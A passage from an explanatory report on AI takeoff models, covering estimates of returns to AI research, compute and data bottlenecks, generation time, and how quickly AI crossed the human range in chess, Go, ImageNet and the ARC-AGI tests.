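| 1.89 | Central value for language models | 2.4 months | 1 day | 10 months |

When r is 0.73, each doubling takes about 1.2 times as long as the one before, and the improvement that takes ten months in the bottom row takes eight years.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure of research effort that doesn't rely on papers. They looked at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025, when its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Over a similar period, algorithmic efficiency in language models grew about threefold a year. They gave computing power two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending. On a logarithmic scale, the calculation is:

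r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This estimate is just below the threshold, and about half the estimate for language models that counts papers as research effort. Both cover much the same technology, so whether the model predicts an explosion can depend on how research effort is measured. If experiments need computing power and its supply stays fixed, Ho and Whitfill's simplest adjustment divides every estimate by three, which puts them all below 1.

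Computer chess has better data on progress, because chess programs have been rated for many years. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports that in 2024 Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated r for chess software at 0.83, with a range of about 0.53 to 1.12. Chess programs are a small and unusual branch of AI, but this estimate is a reason not to treat the higher values of r as settled.

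### Why r could be lower or higher

The strongest reason to think these estimates are too high is that software and computing power improved together. Some methods, including the transformer design behind today's language models, help much more in large training runs than in small ones. If part of the transformer's measured benefit came from growth in computing power, software research would achieve less once that growth stopped.

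A study by Gundlach and colleagues shows how large this effect could be. According to Tadepalli, they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only about 2.6-fold, or about 9% a year, did not depend on scale. If only this part counted as software progress, r would be around 0.1. That is probably too low, because AI companies already train at a large scale and would keep benefiting from methods that work there. But it shows that the data do not yet separate the effect of better ideas from the effect of more computing power.

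Other omissions make estimates of r too low. Most estimates cover only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and leave out later training and the software that lets a model use tools. Estimates based on AI companies also omit the academic research that the companies draw on. Academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than the companies' have, so including them would reduce the measured growth in research effort and raise r.

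Counting papers could bias the result in either direction. Language models often use residual connections, which owe much to work in computer vision, but a count of language papers omits that work. Adding every computer vision paper would include a lot of research that never helped language models. The direction of the bias depends on whether the omitted research grew faster or slower than the counted research.

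Another problem is that economists have tested the equation where research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, whereas an automated workforce might grow a hundredfold in a few years. Better data on the past would not solve this. The equation also has no limit on how many researchers can work usefully at once. Ho and Whitfill note that even infinitely many excellent researchers could not produce infinite progress in five minutes, since they would have to wait for experiments to finish. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the present level of software limits how much extra labour can help. It is more realistic but harder to estimate.

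Ho and Whitfill therefore want experiments. An AI company could give randomly chosen teams different amounts of computing power and compare what they discover, or test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Until someone runs such experiments, the estimates support the view that an acceleration is plausible, but not that we should expect full automation to cause one.

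### Davidson's models, from 2023 to 2026

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy was an early attempt to model a takeoff as a whole. In its model, AI speeds up its own development even before full automation. Effective compute determines what share of cognitive tasks AI can do, including tasks in chip and algorithm design. As AI does more of this research, chips and algorithms improve faster. These improvements and larger budgets raise effective compute, which lets AI do still more of the research.

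AI's help with research can shorten a takeoff. As a hypothetical example, suppose AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to do all cognitive tasks as to do 20% of them. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the takeoff lasts four years. If AI's help raises growth to a hundredfold a year after the first two years, the remaining hundredfold increase takes one year instead of two, and the takeoff lasts three years.

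Davidson's median estimate was also about three years. In his model, AI's work on some tasks could only partly make up for a shortage of human work on others. Tadepalli reports that Davidson set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.67, and any value below 1 has this effect. The three-year estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because Davidson made his assumptions before companies could measure how much AI was contributing to their research. But the idea that partial automation speeds up the later stages of a takeoff remains important in newer models.

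In 2025 Davidson and Thomas Houlden studied what better software could achieve without more chips. Their paper for the research organisation Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, models what happens after AI has automated AI research. It holds computing power constant, including for experiments, while research labour grows in proportion to software quality. According to Tadepalli, Davidson and Houlden base their estimate of r on computer vision, with a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They too allow for both outcomes.

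Davidson and Houlden assume that software and computing power have each produced half of recent AI progress. This changes what Chan and colleagues' example means. If software progress becomes ten times as fast while the supply of chips stays fixed, overall AI progress becomes only five times as fast.

The total gain by that point is also smaller than the speed suggests. In the model, nine doublings take 17 months instead of the 41 or so they would take at the present pace. If software accounts for half of all progress, 41 months of software progress equals about 20 months of ordinary AI development. AI would therefore be only slightly ahead of where it would have been after 17 months of the usual improvement in both software and chips.

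In the same model, the next nine doublings take about six weeks. How far AI gets ahead of people therefore depends mostly on how much room for improvement remains once progress is already fast. If software reaches its limits after the first nine doublings, the acceleration produces a modest lead, but if eighteen are possible, most of the gain arrives too quickly for people to respond.

*When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek, broadens the model to several technologies that improve one another. Better software can help people design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers, who improve the software. Revenue from AI can also pay for more of both. Cunningham and colleagues build on this work and explain how such feedback loops add up.

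Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises the speed of software research by 0.8%. This feedback loop is too weak to make growth accelerate on its own, because research speed would have to rise by more than 1% for each 1% improvement. Suppose the same is true of hardware research, but a 1% improvement in either technology also speeds up research on the other by 0.3%. When both improve by 1%, research on each becomes 1.1% faster, so growth accelerates even though neither loop could cause this alone.

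An r below 1 for software therefore does not rule out an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues report that, in the model of Davidson and his co-authors, automating both software and hardware research fast enough can cause one even if some tasks remain hard to automate. In that paper, an explosion means that research labour and economic output grow to infinity in finite time. The result is a mathematical possibility and gives no date. Chan and colleagues also note that better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a company can use better software almost immediately. An acceleration that needs both hardware and software improvements would probably be much slower than one that needs only software.

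### More workers and cleverer workers

All of these models that rely on E treat research labour as one quantity. Tadepalli objects that this implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks that depend on one another. AI can improve in capability, which is the share of these tasks it can do, and in efficiency, which is how much work it does on them with a given amount of computing power. Higher efficiency is like adding more AI workers, while higher capability lets the existing ones do more kinds of work. The model keeps the number of chips and the number of human researchers fixed.

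If AI only becomes more efficient at tasks it can already do, it produces an enormous amount of work on those tasks while people struggle to keep up with the rest. Under Tadepalli's baseline assumptions, AI that can do half the tasks raises research output at most about sixfold, even with unlimited computing power. AI that can do 90% of them raises it at most about 370-fold. These limits are high, but progress eventually slows unless AI keeps learning new tasks.

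If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same computing power over more tasks. Total research labour cannot exceed the human workforce plus the AI workers the chips can support. Since ideas keep getting harder to find, a workforce of fixed size makes slower and slower progress. A self-sustaining acceleration therefore needs both kinds of improvement.

Tadepalli gives each kind a return that has to exceed 1, much like r. The return to efficiency compares the growth of efficiency on fixed tasks, about 2.5-fold a year, with the growth of staff at leading AI companies, about 2.4-fold a year. The resulting return is 1.07, so doubling research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling that a return of 1 would give.

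The return to capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon developed by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. Since 2023 it has doubled every 131 days. From the lengths of METR's tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still requires people. Excluding the part of the trend that came from more computing power, the return is 3.45, well above the threshold.

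The 60% figure is less reliable than it looks because it depends on how common very long tasks are in AI research, which Tadepalli estimates from only fifteen METR tasks that take people more than four hours. METR's tasks are also scored automatically and have clearer goals than real work. If the remaining human tasks are difficult for reasons other than their length, a longer time horizon may not help AI much with them.

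To allow for such uncertainty, Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with different plausible inputs. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of runs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. A more robust result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of runs. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. On these assumptions, data on how quickly models are becoming more efficient to run would be more useful than another test of what they can do.

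Tadepalli's model still has part of the problem with the students, because it treats better work within a single task as equivalent to more work. An AI that was far better than any person at choosing which ideas to pursue would count only as a more efficient worker on that task. The model also omits the computing power that experiments need, and it always leaves some tasks for people. It is therefore more useful for studying the period when AI is taking over research than the period after no human work is left.

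### Acceleration that stays within AI research

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might improve only some of AI's abilities. Cunningham and colleagues describe growth spurts, in which AI speeds up one part of its own development until another part limits further progress. If two necessary processes each use half the computing power in training, making one of them a thousand times more efficient reduces the total by only about half. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

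Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that produce most economic value. Only the narrow abilities have to improve for the feedback loop to continue. These probably include programming and much of mathematics, where results can be checked quickly. Broad abilities may depend on data that better algorithms cannot supply. In that case, AI could far surpass the best AI researchers within a year or two, while people keep their lead for much longer in work such as managing staff, where good results are harder to recognise.

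## What could slow the feedback: computing power, data, hard tasks and time

An r above 1 makes AI research accelerate only if research labour is the only scarce input. But AI research also needs chips for experiments, data for training and people for whatever AI can't yet do, and some steps take months no matter how many researchers there are. Any of these could become a bottleneck, an input or task that limits the whole process however plentiful the others become.

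### Whether researchers can replace experiments

Suppose a company has a hundred times as many researchers but the same chips. The new researchers could choose experiments more carefully, design them better and try ideas on small models first, so their labour would partly replace computing power. But if every promising idea still had to be tested in a large experiment, most of the researchers would spend their time waiting for chips.

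Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 2 and wages double relative to the price of computing power, a company will use four times as much computing power per researcher. If it is 0, the company will use the same amount per researcher whatever the prices. With a fixed stock of chips, more labour can keep raising research output if the elasticity is above 1, but output approaches a ceiling if it is below 1.

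Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Using 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they compared the prices of labour and computing power with how much of each the company used. They analysed the data in two ways and got opposite results.

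In the first version, researchers work with raw computing power. As computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, companies used much more of it per employee, which gives an estimated elasticity of substitution of 2.58. At that value, labour can easily replace computing power, so an intelligence explosion without new chips requires only that r is above 1.

In the second version, researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models, so the number a company can run is its research computing power divided by the amount needed to train a leading model. Leading models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each operation became cheaper. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing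 without extra experiments, so an explosion with fixed chips would require ideas to get easier to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

An elasticity of exactly 1 gives a result in between. If computing power accounts for two thirds of research spending, r has to exceed 3. Ho and Whitfill make an equivalent adjustment by dividing their estimates by three.

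The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, a ratio that one news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this means the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Data with a constant number of experiments can't show how companies respond to the price of experiments, so Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second version's estimate "could be badly wrong". The ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024, and experiments took the other 90%.

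The first version has problems too. If it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, but doing so changed it completely. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently, the elasticity in the first version fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold, although they describe their results as qualitatively similar in all their checks.

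The most useful evidence would show how well small experiments predict the behaviour of large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small training runs, and that more research might improve these predictions. A company that learns to rely on experiments a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many, but in Whitfill and Wu's model this one-off improvement doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To change them, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

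If labour cannot replace experiments at all, a huge automated workforce would do little to speed up progress. Progress could still continue, as it does now, at whatever pace the growing supply of chips allowed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

### Gains that depend on scale

Chips may also account for much of what looks like software progress. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the inventions that produced this gain.

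They started with a small modern language model, replaced its components with older ones and measured how much more computing power it then needed to perform equally well. Most of the newer components individually less than doubled its efficiency. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to the transformer, made it 7.9 times as efficient as a model from before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

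The results changed when Gundlach and colleagues trained models of several sizes, comparing the transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), an earlier design for language models. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing power to reach a modest level of performance, and about one twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the computing power of 2023, they estimate that the switch to the transformer made training 352 times as efficient. A better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more at larger scales, multiplied efficiency by another 3.7, and everything else they counted multiplied it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Tadepalli's total for the same study, 6,930, is higher, but the part that does not depend on scale is the same.

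A company that trains the same design at ever larger sizes gains efficiency relative to the LSTM every year without inventing anything. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of recent models rises by about 63% a year in this way when measured against the LSTM, but does not rise at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. If computing power stopped growing, this kind of gain would end, and any further progress would have to come from new ideas.

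Without growing computing power, researchers might also discard good new methods, because a method that is excellent in large training runs may look unremarkable or even harmful in small ones. Gundlach and colleagues think progress in algorithms may have been only about 20-fold in small training runs, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to hardware over ten years.

These conclusions extrapolate a long way from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so a small error in the measured trend would greatly change the estimate for 2023. Ho and colleagues, who fitted statistical models to published results, found that changes in how performance improves with scale had contributed very little. The experiments isolate the effect of each design more directly, but the published results include large models. Neither covers the gains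 since 2023 from reinforcement learning and from models that reason at length before answering.

Companies would also keep today's enormous computing power during a freeze. If an automated workforce discovered another advance as large as the transformer, the company could benefit from it immediately. But such discoveries are rare. The transformer alone accounts for 72% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Software progress may therefore come in occasional jumps, and nobody knows how much sooner a hundred times as many researchers would produce the next one.

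### Data and the speed of feedback

Computing power is of limited use without data to train on. As new internet text runs short, developers increasingly train models on the models' own successful attempts at problems. This works well in mathematics and programming because a computer can check a proof or run a program's tests within seconds.

AI research has some of the same advantages. An AI system can change a training program, measure whether the model learns faster and keep the change if it does, so Chan and colleagues think data may limit the research loop less than it limits AI's progress in fields such as biology.

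An AI system that has to learn which crop varieties resist drought can propose a million varieties overnight, but a field trial takes a season. With more land, it could test more varieties at once and learn more each season, but the season would be just as long. It also takes time to learn whether a newly hired manager was a good choice or whether a treaty will last. In such cases, computing power can improve the analysis of the results without making them arrive sooner.

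Better algorithms may ease the data shortage. Cunningham and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues' argument that most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data, in which case data would not become a bottleneck. Richer AI companies can also pay for more data, and wider use of AI generates it. But a more efficient model still needs some examples of success and failure, and for many kinds of work nobody has recorded them.

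Ord argues that even unlimited computing power might not make AI better than people at everything. Performance could level off on tasks that have no automatic way to rate answers. He gives the example of an AI system whose average time between mistakes rises towards infinity. This means only that the system's reliability on one kind of task is approaching 100%, and it could still be poor at another kind.

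### The last tenth of the work

The economist Charles Jones calls tasks that hold back everything around them "weak links". Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 90 spent on work that AI can do and 10 on decisions that only people can make. If AI did its part ten times as fast, the project would take 19 days, which is already most of the possible saving. If AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so it would be only ten times as fast overall, and making the AI better at that work would not shorten it further.

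In software development, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%. If the project arithmetic applied exactly, coding would account for about 36% of the work behind a release. That calculation is only illustrative, because 180% is the largest of the increases in activity and developers may have put some of the extra code into bigger releases. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat a rise in code as an equal rise in finished products.

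The tenfold limit assumes that the human part of the project cannot shrink. In practice, plentiful work of one kind can partly make up for a shortage of another. A researcher who can run every plausible experiment needs less judgement about which to run. Tadepalli expresses the limit as:

maximum speed-up = (1 ÷ share of tasks left to people)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With 10% of tasks left to people, the result depends enormously on σ:

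| σ | Maximum speed-up with 90% of tasks automated |
|---|---|
| 0, no substitution | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 100-fold |
| 0.61, Tadepalli's baseline | about 370-fold |
| 0.67, Davidson's value in 2023 | about 1,100-fold |

All of these are ceilings that assume unlimited AI labour. People could probably follow the acceleration in the first row, but not the one in the last. No one has directly measured σ for AI research.

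The stronger reply to the weak-links argument is that the human share could fall below 10%. Even with no substitution, cutting it from 10% to 5% doubles the maximum speed-up, and cutting it to 1% raises the maximum to a hundredfold. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some tasks, but an intelligence explosion can still occur if their share shrinks quickly enough. Weak links therefore limit progress for as long as they last, but we can't tell from the argument how long that will be.

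The remaining tasks may well be the hardest to automate. A common guess is that AI will lack research taste, the ability to recognise which questions are worth pursuing. The evidence is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly relative to human ones, and another that found AI weak both at taste and at carrying out the work. A high rating is also only weak evidence that an idea would work.

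### Fast algorithms, slower everything else

AI could automate nearly all of AI research and still improve slowly at other work. Automated research requires only the narrow abilities that improve algorithms, so it can speed up even if AI's broader abilities improve slowly.

Whether AI's broad abilities also improve faster depends on how much each gain in algorithmic efficiency adds to them. In Chan and colleagues' example of an acceleration, the first four doublings of efficiency take 4.5, 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. Suppose these doublings raise some measure of broad ability, such as performance at ordinary office work, by 10%, 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%. That measure then improves by about 2.2% a month during the first doubling but only about 0.6% a month during the fourth, even though AI research is accelerating.

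The effect could fade in this way where data are the limit. Cunningham and colleagues find it plausible that training larger models alone will be enough to surpass people at optimising algorithms, but not at other practical work. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems.

The research loop itself may also weaken. For example, if two necessary processes start out using equal amounts of computing power and AI can improve only the second, a 1% improvement in the second initially raises overall efficiency by about 0.5%. Once that process is ten times as efficient, it uses only one eleventh of the total, so another 1% improvement raises overall efficiency by about 0.09%. Each round of improvement helps the next one less, and the growth spurt ends unless AI also learns to improve the first process.

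Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes little computing power, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new architectures, where a proper test can require a large training run. This is a serious limit if Gundlach and colleagues are right that a single architecture change produced most of the past gains. AI might quickly exhaust the easy improvements, and further progress would then depend on new architectures, which it is least able to help discover.

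People would then keep their advantage longest in work whose results are slow or hard to check, such as managing staff. Chan and colleagues accept that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics and cyber operations long before it does so in general, which would give society more time to respond. But skills from checkable work may carry over. Practice at mathematics, for example, might improve the careful reasoning needed to work out why a team is failing. How long people keep these advantages depends more on how much carries over than on how fast AI gets better at mathematics.

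### The length of a generation

Some delays would remain even if AI could do every task and had all the chips and data it needed. Ord examines them using a version of the research equation:

dA/dt = k·A^s

Here k is a constant and s equals 1 + λ − β, so s is above 1 exactly when r is above 1. In that case the equation predicts infinite A at a finite date, which on a graph is a vertical asymptote. Ord shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without doing this. His example is:

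dA/dt = A log A

The growth rate of A is log A, the natural logarithm, so it rises without limit as A rises and eventually exceeds the rate of any exponential. To solve the equation, call the logarithm u. The growth rate of A is also the speed at which u rises, so du/dt = u. That makes u grow exponentially and A grow as an exponential of an exponential:

A(t) = A₀^(e^t)

If A starts at 2 and time runs in years, A is about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. An ordinary exponential with the same initial growth rate would reach only 4, 8 and 16. Yet A is finite at every date. The first doubling takes 0.69 years, the second 0.41 and the third 0.29, and later ones shrink roughly in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of that series grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings would take an infinite amount of time. In Chan and colleagues' example,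 by contrast, infinitely many doublings fit into about 19 months.

Ord thinks the A log A equation could describe researchers who learn a little from one another, so that each contributes slightly more as their number grows. But the progress it describes would easily slow if ideas got harder to find. His argument about generation time is more general.

Generation time is how long the feedback loop takes to get from an AI system to the successor it helps build. A new model cannot help with research until someone has built it, but the research equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each small gain sped up research immediately. If a generation takes three months, there are only four in a year, and each can add only a finite amount. If the first generation doubles A once, the second doubles it twice, the third three times and so on, A is 1,024 times its starting value after one year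 and about 69 billion times after two. This growth eventually outpaces every exponential, but A is still finite at every date.

A vertical asymptote requires infinitely many generations in a finite time, so generation time has to shrink towards zero quickly. Generations that last 3 months, then 1.5, then 0.75, and so on, take six months in total, but if they last 3 months, then 1.5, then 1, then 0.75, following the series above, the total time grows without limit. The size of each improvement matters little. Ord proves that adding the same fixed amount to A in every generation produces an asymptote if generation times shrink fast enough, and that no finite gains produce one if they don't.

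Chan and colleagues report that training a leading model can take three months or more. Algorithmic efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months. If AI research moved at ten times today's pace, efficiency would double nearly 27 times a year, or almost seven times in each three-month generation. Every new model would need algorithms about 100 times as efficient as the last one's. During each training run, the company would have to do its research with the previous model.

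Companies can shorten the loop by improving a finished model with further training or better software tools, without starting again. These changes can take from seconds to weeks, but Ord expects the quickest ones to stop producing gains unless the underlying model also improves. Companies can also shorten the training run itself by making it more efficient. A company that doubles its training efficiency can produce the same model in half the time or a better one in the full three months, but it can't get both benefits in full. In an early example, Whitfill and Wu report that AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, found improvements that cut training time by 1%, which would save less than a day in three months.

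Suppose generations nevertheless get 10% shorter each time, from 13 weeks down to a minimum of one week. The company reaches the minimum after about 28 months and 25 generations. If every generation improves A by the same percentage, the growth rate is then 13 times what it was at the start, but it stops rising. Ord considers it quite plausible that progress will follow this kind of pattern, speeding up as machines take over the loop, continuing at a fast but steady exponential rate, and then levelling off as AI approaches some limit of its hardware, algorithms or data.

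It would be hard to tell which path AI was on while the growth was happening. If AI's growth rate rose from 10% a month to 20% and then 30%, many models would suggest an approaching asymptote, but Ord points out that the rate could keep rising in this pattern forever without growth reaching one. He recommends that governments consider requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

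A minimum generation time rules out infinite growth, but it is much weaker evidence against a fast takeoff. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would mean that each year brought a decade of progress at the human pace.

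## How long AI took to cross the human range in single tasks

AI has already passed the best people at several tasks, so we can check how long it took to get there from a beginner's level. In 2020, AI Impacts collected such cases and looked for the year of the first attempt at each task, the year a program matched a human beginner, and the year one matched the best people. The cases are old, but they cover the whole human range, unlike most of the newer evidence.

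### Five crossings up to 2020

Chess has the longest record of ratings. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts the crossing in 1957, with a program rated about 800 Elo, a beginner's level. It dates the end to 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2,902, above the highest rating any person had reached by 2020, which was 2,882. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but one match does not show that a machine is the stronger player overall.

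AI took more than 30 years to cross the human range in Go. Programs were better than beginners by 1987 at the latest, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020). DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, and by October a newer version was winning 89 games out of 100 against the version that beat him. In English draughts, the crossing took about 38 years, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020). That period ends in 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before illness forced him to withdraw.

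AI took about 20 years to go from beginner to high professional level at the strategy video game StarCraft, according to Korzekwa (2020), *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional 5–0 in December 2018, but it was not yet better than everyone. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that the following year it ranked in the top 0.15% of about 90,000 players in its region, or among the best 135 or so.

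AI crossed the human range much faster in image recognition. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and the test allows five guesses at what each one shows. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), AI took over 14 years to match an untrained person and three more to match a trained one.

| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years between | Years above human level |
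|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 | 14 by 2020, still improving |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 | Over 3 by 2020 |
| English draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38, at least 33 | 13, until programs could guarantee a draw |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018, high professional only | About 20 | The best players were still ahead in 2019 |
| ImageNet | 2012, untrained person | 2015, trained person | 3 | Over 5 by 2020, improving more slowly |

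The dates for beginner level are the weakest part of the table. The chess date comes from a diagram that cites no source, and the Go date comes from informed guesses, because early Go programs did not play in tournaments. For StarCraft, Korzekwa relied on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. They were describing the original 1998 game, while AlphaStar played StarCraft II, so the measured crossing spans two different games. Many observers also thought AlphaStar won because it could give commands faster and more accurately than any person. Korzekwa (2019) considers this complaint mostly correct in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*.

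An error of five years hardly changes the result for chess, but it could more than double the three years for ImageNet. AI Impacts based its untrained level on five acquaintances, who got between 74% and 89% of the images right, and its trained level on a single annotator with an error rate of 5.1%. The forum post *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats that annotator as an average human. It sets beginner level at about twice the annotator's error rate and superhuman level at half the annotator's rate, so by its definition the crossing lasted from 2013 to 2017. Under either definition, AI crossed the human range within a few years.

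The same post estimates that AI took 18 years to go from above-average to unbeatable play in limit hold 'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. That period runs from a 1997 program to the one that solved the game in 2015. Polaris, which the University of Alberta developed in 2007, had already beaten a team of six professionals, so the period would be several years shorter if it ended when AI beat professionals.

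### What the chess ratings imply about the human range

Between a beginner's 800 points and the human record of 2,882 lie about 2,080 Elo points. Chess programs covered them in 49 years:

2,082 points ÷ 49 years ≈ 42 points a year

The average player has a rating of about 1,500. At 42 points a year, a program would take about 16 years to rise from beginner to average, and another 33 years to pass the best player in the world.

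Chess is a problem for the argument that AI will cross the human range quickly because the range is narrow. The human range in chess is wide, at 2,082 rating points. Odds rise tenfold for every 400 points, so that gap corresponds to odds of about 160,000 to one. Chess programs spent 49 of the 63 years from 1957 to 2020 between beginner and champion level.

Yudkowsky's argument was about general intelligence, however, and a chess rating also reflects years of practice at one game. Two people with nearly identical brains can be 2,000 points apart if only one of them has studied chess. This is a fair defence of the argument, but it also limits what we can infer from it about jobs. People in skilled work have practised too, so an expert may be far more capable than a novice even if their brains are similar.

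Chess programs improved at nearly the same rate after passing human level as before. Between 2006 and 2020 the best program's rating rose from 2,902 to 3,558, or about 47 points a year. We should expect this when a system's skill does not help to build its successor, and a stronger chess program is no better at writing chess programs. Chess is therefore good evidence about the width of the human range in one skill, but it is not evidence about an AI that improves AI research.

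AI can start near expert level in a task and still take a long time to match experts. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* covers programs that detect an eye disease from photographs of the retina. The earliest, in 1996, caught 88.4% of cases and correctly cleared 83.5% of healthy eyes. Fourteen eye specialists averaged 82% and 95%, so the program was already close to expert level. Google's program matched a group of specialists in late 2016. Johnson's summary puts this last stretch at about ten years, but the dates given make it twenty.

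### Puzzles, contests and the pace since 2025

Recent cases look very different. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The best AI scores stayed below 20% for five years, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). They began to climb in 2024. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

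ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as the original test but harder rules. People take about 300 seconds on a typical puzzle, compared with 30 seconds in the original. Human test-takers averaged 60%. The best AI score rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 84.6% in February 2026, passing the human average within nine months. OpenAI reported a score of 95.0% in September 2026.

That is not a crossing of the whole human range. More than 400 untrained people helped establish that every puzzle was solvable, but this does not mean that any one person could solve them all, and nobody has published the score of a very good human solver who trained for the test. The human average is also uncertain. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that it is unclear which set of puzzles the 60% refers to. The post also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 52.9% of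 the puzzles at $1.90 each, while the human participants received $5 per puzzle plus an attendance fee. On these figures, AI was already cheaper than people before it outperformed the average person.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 people, who between them solved all 135 games. The best AI score was 0.37% at release. It reached 7.8% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.2% with Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

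These percentages measure efficiency as well as success. For each level of a game, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula as:

score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

The score cannot exceed 100%, and the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. An AI that takes ten times as many actions as that player to finish a level scores 1%, one that takes twice as many scores 25%, and one that takes 1.25 times as many scores 64%. Because the score squares the ratio of human to AI actions, a steady gain in efficiency looks like a sudden rise near human level. Squaring explains only part of the rise, because the early models also failed to finish most games.

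The software around a model, called a harness, can affect a score as much as the model does. Astra's 62.7% comes from a standard harness that lets a model keep notes as it plays, which is the fairest basis for comparing companies. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserves the model's earlier reasoning. ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes how OpenAI had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 7.8% to 38.3% in July by changing two harness settings.

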